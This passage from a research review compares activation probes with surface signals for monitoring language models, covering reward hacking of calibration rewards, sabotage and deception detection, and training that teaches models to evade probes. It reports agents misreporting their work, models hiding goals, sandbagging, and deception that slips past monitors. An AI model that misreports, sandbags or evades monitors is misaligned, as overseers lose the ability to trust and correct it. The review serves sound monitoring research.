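Brier-1 gave results close to those of training for correctness alone. Brier-2 more than halved accuracy on the hard HotpotQA questions and reduced it less on the easy ones, as the theory predicts. Hacking didn't appear on every dataset. On the original HotpotQA, all four rewards gave an accuracy of about 65%, and on BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, Brier-2 did no noticeable harm.

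A model that hacks its reward can score very well on the usual measures of a monitor. Suppose it answers "Unknown" with zero confidence to every hard question. Those answers are wrong, but its stated confidence is accurate and correctly ranks them as the least likely to be right. Calibration error and AUROC may both improve while the model becomes less useful. Anyone who trains for calibration should therefore compare the model's accuracy with that of a version trained only for correctness.

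*Beyond Binary Rewards* had already introduced the Brier-1 reward as part of a method called RLCR. On tasks like those used in training, RLCR did slightly better than ordinary reasoning training combined with a separate classifier that predicts errors. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) applied a calibration reward only after the model had finished its reasoning. Most of the remaining errors then came with low confidence, and reasoning accuracy did not fall.

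These are the clearest cases of training that strengthens a signal, but they concern only verbalized confidence. They also require the ability to train the model and a way to check answers, so customers of a closed model depend on the provider to do the training.

### Four ways a target can fail

Many of these failures are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop measuring what it used to. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of the law. The table matches each with a case from this section.

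| Variant | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for noise. | On some problems, the most confident sample was usually wrong, and training made the model surer of the error. |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal in its normal range but not at extreme values. | Moderately low entropy tends to accompany right answers, but the lowest entropy comes from endless repetition. |
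| Causal | The measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. | Removing hedges doesn't correct the answers that contained them. |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal learns to raise the measure. | A model learned to add a solved problem to its answer to please a frozen scorer. |

The remedy depends on the variant. Making the measure less noisy, for example by averaging over more samples, helps with the regressional variant. Stopping training early or keeping the model close to its original version helps with the extremal variant, because it keeps the measure in its normal range. Neither approach helps with the causal variant, because changing how much a model hedges doesn't remove its errors, even when the change is small and careful.

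The adversarial match is the loosest, because a model in training needn't have a goal of its own. The reward makes any behaviour that raises the score more likely, including behaviour the designers didn't foresee. Training against a monitor can therefore teach a model to hide what the monitor detects.

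## How do they compare with monitors that read internal activations?

In most direct comparisons, monitors that read a model's activations detect errors and unsafe behaviour better than surface features do, and they add very little computation. But a probe detects only what its training labels describe. Like surface features, it can respond to wording instead of deception and lose accuracy on new data.

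### How a linear probe works

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, its activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each. A linear probe gives every activation in one layer a fixed weight, adds up the weighted values, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

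where $\mathbf{h}$ holds the activations, $\mathbf{w}$ the weights, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6. The weighted sum would be 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.9. With $b = -0.5$, the total is 0.4 and the score is about 0.60.

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. The developer collects outputs and labels each one as good or bad.
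2. The developer runs these texts through the model and saves the activations. The model itself doesn't change.
3. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best separate the two groups.
4. The developer picks a layer and a threshold using other labelled outputs.

An output has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining them. It can use only the last token, average over all tokens, or take the highest score of any token. Some newer probes are small neural networks that use activations from several layers and retain information from earlier tokens.

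### Cost and access

A linear probe on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token. Calculating exact token entropy takes more, because it adds up a term for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens. Both are negligible compared with the about 16 billion operations per token that the model itself needs.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every interaction with a second model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of running the service. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put probes of this kind into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

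Larger probes also slow the model very little. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Reflection AI's Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. The probe scores every token of the prompt and the response. With 64 people using the model at once, it reduced output speed by 0.6%, though it ran on an additional GPU.

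| Monitor | Work per token | What the operator must prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | One addition | A threshold |
| Token entropy | A sum over the possible next tokens | A threshold |
| Linear probe | One multiplication and one addition per activation | Labelled outputs, a new probe for each model, and a threshold |
| Second model | Up to as much as the monitored model needs | A prompt, and usually a threshold |

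Most of the effort in using a probe goes into preparing it. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on more than a million labelled chunks of text. The operator also needs serving software that passes the activations to the probe. Each model needs its own probe, because the same activation can mean different things in two models. A token count at least measures the same thing in every model, even if the threshold has to change.

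Customers of closed models can't read the models' activations. They can instead run an open-weight model over the finished text and probe that model, as *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did with transcripts from Google's Gemini. Such a probe can detect signs of deception in the text, but it has no access to computation that the original model didn't write down.

### Detecting a wrong step and predicting a wrong answer

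Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) give the most detailed comparison on errors in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and wrote out the correct working. They then made 900 corrupted versions by replacing the result of one step with a wrong value and recalculating the later steps from it. They planted five kinds of error: a result one too high, a result ten times too large, a wrong operation, a wrong unit, and a percentage subtracted from 100.

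Goel and colleagues tested five model variants on traces from this set of 1,400. For each variant, they trained a linear probe at every layer to separate corrupted from clean working. They also calculated six surface signals from the token probabilities of the model's reply: mean entropy, peak entropy, mean entropy over the first 20 tokens, the lowest probability of any top-ranked token, the average top-two margin and the average log-probability. The table gives AUROCs.

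| Model | Probe, planted error | Best surface signal, planted error | Probe, wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning off | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning on | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probes detected planted errors almost perfectly. Testing them on new problems changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. When Goel and colleagues left one kind of error out of the training data, the probes still detected it with an AUROC of at least 0.916.

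Hedges did not help detect errors. None of the four variants without reasoning hedged in any of its 258 responses, and Qwen3 with reasoning on hedged in 1.9% of its responses. When asked for a confidence level, the models almost always gave the highest or lowest value, and answers at both extremes were wrong about equally often. With reasoning on, Qwen3's replies tended to have lower peak entropy when the working contained an error (AUROC 0.308), so an alarm for high entropy would have done worse than chance.

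However, the comparison overstates the probes' advantage. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt already scored about 0.91 at the embedding layer, where the model has looked up its tokens but not yet processed them. The words and numbers in the prompt were therefore enough to detect most of the planted errors, and a text-only classifier might have scored nearly as well as the probe. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, while the surface signals had no training. Peak entropy scored exactly 0.500 in both tests on both Llama models, which suggests that the recorded value never varied.

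As the last column of the table shows, the probes did not score higher when a planted error led to a wrong final answer on a problem the model could otherwise solve. They flagged 96% to 100% of corrupted traces, so they couldn't separate the traces in which the error led to a wrong answer from those in which the model recovered. Counting how many steps the probes flagged didn't help either.

This result is better evidence about the labels than about activations, because the probes were trained to recognise a wrong earlier step, and Goel and colleagues did not train one on wrong final answers. The sample was also small. The accuracy figures for Qwen3 are consistent with 86 problems per condition, and the model solved about 25 of them without a planted error and with reasoning off. Only those 25 or so could count as failures, so the AUROC has a margin of error of at least ±0.13.

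The earlier tests by Tan, Sun and colleagues showed that probes trained on wrong answers do better, so an operator who wants to catch wrong answers should label answers rather than individual steps.

### Misuse and sabotage

For cyber misuse, Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with a second model, Kimi K3, that read the text. They set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, and Kimi K3 72.7%. A language model had labelled both the training and the test chunks under the same policy, so the probe could learn how that policy separates attack from defence. This favours the probe if Kimi K3 was only given a prompt.

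Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks on Beam from Gray Swan, the company behind the cheating tracker described earlier. When they counted every attack that the probe flagged by the end of the response as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had adapted to Beam but not to the probe. Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who could adapt to the monitor.

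Sabotage is harder to recognise because the agent's individual actions can look ordinary. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, roughly half of which contained a statement that the speaker had reason to know was false. They tested the probes on agents that were given an ordinary task and, in some runs, also told to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the monitor added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The model has to process a few extra tokens per step but doesn't have to generate any.

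The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, and 0.980 on BashArena, a set of command-line tasks. The best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. These AUROC gaps are small, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than Kimi K3 did.

The comparison has three weaknesses:

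- Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test data, so the real false-positive rate could be higher.
- The text monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, which might have revealed the plan.
- Commercial models did worse as monitors partly because their providers blocked many of the requests.

In one of their tests, a simple surface feature did about as well as the most complex probe. The model was asked a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and the score was the log-probability of a reply admitting a lie minus that of a reply denying it. On eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, this score had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. It did worse than the best probes at detecting sabotage at a 1% false-positive rate. Still, an operator with access to log-probabilities could try this question before building a probe. Similarly, *Confidently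 Deceptive* found that verbalized confidence often revealed deception that the token probabilities of the answer did not.

A probe can also miss a goal that isn't active. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend one cloud provider to enterprise customers and deny doing so. The probe detected 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-positive rate. When the system prompt described a free-tier user, the probe detected 2% of the same denials. The model had learned to behave normally with free-tier users, so it is unclear whether these denials count as lies.

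### A high AUROC with many missed cases

Zhang and colleagues studied agents that misreport their work. The agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Amazon, under pressures such as a faulty tool or a conflicting order. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its query limit, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. An automatic judge compared each report with a record of the agent's actions. It found deception in 24.8% of the clear cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none for Claude Opus 5.

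Longer runs were not consistently more deceptive. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception but fairly short runs, while query limits made some other agents' runs much longer without much deception. These comparisons are across models and types of pressure, so length could still help to distinguish a single agent's deceptive runs from its honest ones.

The probe for false claims, which read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the transcripts, had an AUROC of 0.979. Its performance at strict thresholds was much less impressive:

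| False-positive rate per turn | Runs with false claims caught (of 37) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) |

The false-positive rates are per turn, but runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, a 2% rate per turn would flag $1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 28\%$ of honest runs at least once. The true share is probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs, but it could be well above 2%. A probe that also covered omissions and evasive wording caught only 35.9% of deceptive runs at the 2% threshold. All these shares are rough because there were so few positive cases.

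### Is the probe reading the wording?

A high score may also come from words that any text monitor could find. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined a dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B sometimes denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has been shown to know. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge. Of the 2,000 honest answers, only 135 were. A monitor that flags every denial therefore has

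$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{125/139 - 135/2000}{2} \approx 0.916,$$

without reading any activations. A conventional probe scored 0.936, hardly better, and it flagged none of the lies at a threshold set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

Al Zami and colleagues also measured how well randomly chosen directions in the activations ranked the answers. The top 2.5% of these directions had an AUROC above 0.926, so an AUROC of 0.9 on this dataset is weak evidence that a probe has found anything related to lying. Random directions are a useful baseline for probes, as length is for surface features.

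A better test keeps the wording fixed. In 190 cases, Llama replied "I do not know the answer," which was a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112. Length and hedging cannot distinguish the lies from the honest replies here, because every reply is identical. The conventional probe still scored 0.779. A probe built to detect whether the model knows an answer scored 0.793, above the range that random directions usually reach (up to 0.733). Probes derived from role-play, which compare activations when the model plays deceptive and honest characters, scored between 0.712 and 0.721, within that range.

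So activations can reveal something that the visible text can't, though the advantage is smaller than the scores on the full dataset suggest. In this test, however, the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so a probe could have detected the topic rather than the lie. The knowledge probe also failed on one of the other three models, Gemma, though that test included only 34 lies.

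### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Most probes are trained on lies that researchers instructed a model to tell, because these are easy to produce. They may not detect lies that a model tells without instructions. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scenarios in which an assistant has information it may be tempted to hide, such as a failed safety check. The probe scored a deceptive response above the truthful response to the same scenario 90% to 100% of the time for instructed lies, but only 53% to 72% of the time for spontaneous ones. It flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Llama 3.3 70B.

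This failure doesn't show in the probes' overall AUROCs, which were 0.94 and 0.98 on the two models, because spontaneous lies made up only 9% and 4% of the deceptive responses in the test.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle, and many misled through omission or euphemism. In one example, the "deceptive" response disclosed that explosives had passed a checkpoint, in almost the same words as the truthful one, and a disputable label like this can make a detector look worse than it is.

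In a more encouraging test from *Telling FIBS*, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes falsely, without being told to lie. Probes separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the test used only answers that a judge rated as maximally deceptive or fully truthful. Probes may detect blatant spontaneous lies well and subtle ones poorly, but no test here compares the two in the same model.

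### New data

Probes can fail badly on a new type of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained general probes for Mistral Small 24B and tested them on four datasets. The table gives AUROCs for ordinary linear probes a fifth and two thirds of the way through the model's layers. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the same dataset.

| Type of lie | General probe, early layer | General probe, later layer | Probe trained on this dataset, later layer |
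|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| False answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means the general probe ranked honest answers as more suspicious than lies. The best layer also changed with the dataset, and more complex probes didn't solve the problem. The high scores in the last column show that the activations contain information separating the answers in each dataset, though the 0.95 may mostly reflect the wording of denials.

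Thresholds transfer poorly too. In tests by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, probes trained on the same kind of data they were tested on caught 90% of lies with a false-positive rate below 3% in models larger than 1 billion parameters. Probes trained on a different dataset had a false-positive rate above 30% when catching the same share of lies in the Qwen models. If 50 of 1,000 responses were lies, precision would fall from about 61% to 14%.

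Probes that average their scores across tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful passage takes up 100 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt. If each harmful token scores 5 before conversion to a probability and every other token scores −1, the average is −0.94 and the prompt looks safe. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that keep the highest scores instead of averaging, and these worked better on long prompts. However, taking the maximum, whether of probe scores or of entropy, makes false alarms more likely on longer harmless texts, because they have more chances to contain one high-scoring token.

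These results are not directly comparable with the losses Althoubi measured for surface features, because the tasks differ. Length usually kept some ranking ability on new benchmarks, whereas the rankings from some probes reversed. An operator can also check a surface feature on a new task with a small labelled sample, while a failing probe may need thousands of new training examples.

### Training pressure

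Cooney and colleagues provide the closest comparison of surface features and probes after training. The table gives medians for three detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. The log-probability classifier uses the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. The answer probe averages over the tokens of the suspect answer. The follow-up probe reads the model's reply when it is asked whether it lied.

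| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability classifier | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Answer probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The surface signal was slightly better on prompted lies and clearly worse on trained ones. The answer probe could still rank trained lies to some extent, but its threshold was nearly useless, so a new threshold might recover some of the lost performance.

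Cooney and colleagues tested whether training caused the drops in performance by prompting untrained models to hide what they knew about a user's gender. The log-probability classifier and the answer probe did poorly on these models too, so the unfamiliar behaviour explains much of their failure. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training caused its drop in performance on the trained models.

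Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their FIBS probes on seven of the same kinds of trained model. The probes did much better on most of them but scored only 0.63 on the model trained to underperform at mathematics. These probes were of a new, more complex kind and were trained on far more data, so it's unclear which change helped.

None of these models learned to evade a detector. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues came closer to training models to do so. They used a probe to decide which responses an expensive, reliable labeller should check, and a simulated cheap labeller, which usually preferred lies, judged the rest. Training therefore favoured lies that the probe missed. When the probe caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies made up between 14% (the 405-billion-parameter Llama) and 34% (the 1-billion-parameter version) of the trained models' responses. When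 it caught only 70%, the share of deceptive responses from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30% before training to 74% afterwards.

A new probe fitted to the trained model's activations did not change the rate of undetected lies, so the original probe was not simply out of date. The model seems to have moved towards kinds of deception that linear probes have trouble detecting, an example of Goodhart's law. Earlier studies reviewed by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues also found that a model can learn to evade an activation monitor when training directly rewards low monitor scores. In one of those studies, a strong enough limit on how far the model could drift from its original behaviour prevented this.

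A model can stop hedging without changing anything else, but hiding information from a probe may require changing how it produces the answer. That would make probes harder to defeat by accident, though no study seems to have tested both kinds of monitor under the same training pressure.

### Using the cheap monitor to call the costly one

An operator doesn't have to choose a single monitor. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a second model using two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

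- If the probe's score is at or below $\tau_1$, the system accepts the prompt.
- If the score is at or above $\tau_2$, the system flags it.
- If the score is in between, the second model decides.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided 8% of cases, combining it with the probe produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. One version had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that Flash read only about 2% of the prompts, if those prompts were of typical length.

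A surface feature could fill the same role, but only if it ranks outputs well. The second model never sees a bad output that the first monitor accepts. Suppose the operator wants at least 90% of bad outputs to reach the second model. If scores for good and bad outputs follow bell curves of equal width, the share of good outputs that the second model must also read depends on the first monitor's AUROC:

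| AUROC of the first monitor | Good outputs sent to the second model |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 82% |
| 0.75 | 63% |
| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.98 | 5% |

Entropy had an AUROC of about 0.60 in Wilhelm and Kao's test on agents, so using it as a filter would save less than a fifth of the second model's work. Length often scores around 0.75 at detecting wrong answers and would save a little over a third. A probe that scores 0.98 would save about 95%, if it keeps that score on real traffic.

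Adding surface features to a probe's score has helped little so far, either in detecting explicit cheating in Wilhelm and Kao's test or in detecting wrong answers on new benchmarks in Althoubi's. Combining two monitors helps most when they miss different cases. An operator can check whether a surface feature and a probe do so by counting how many of the probe's misses the surface feature catches at the same false-positive rate.
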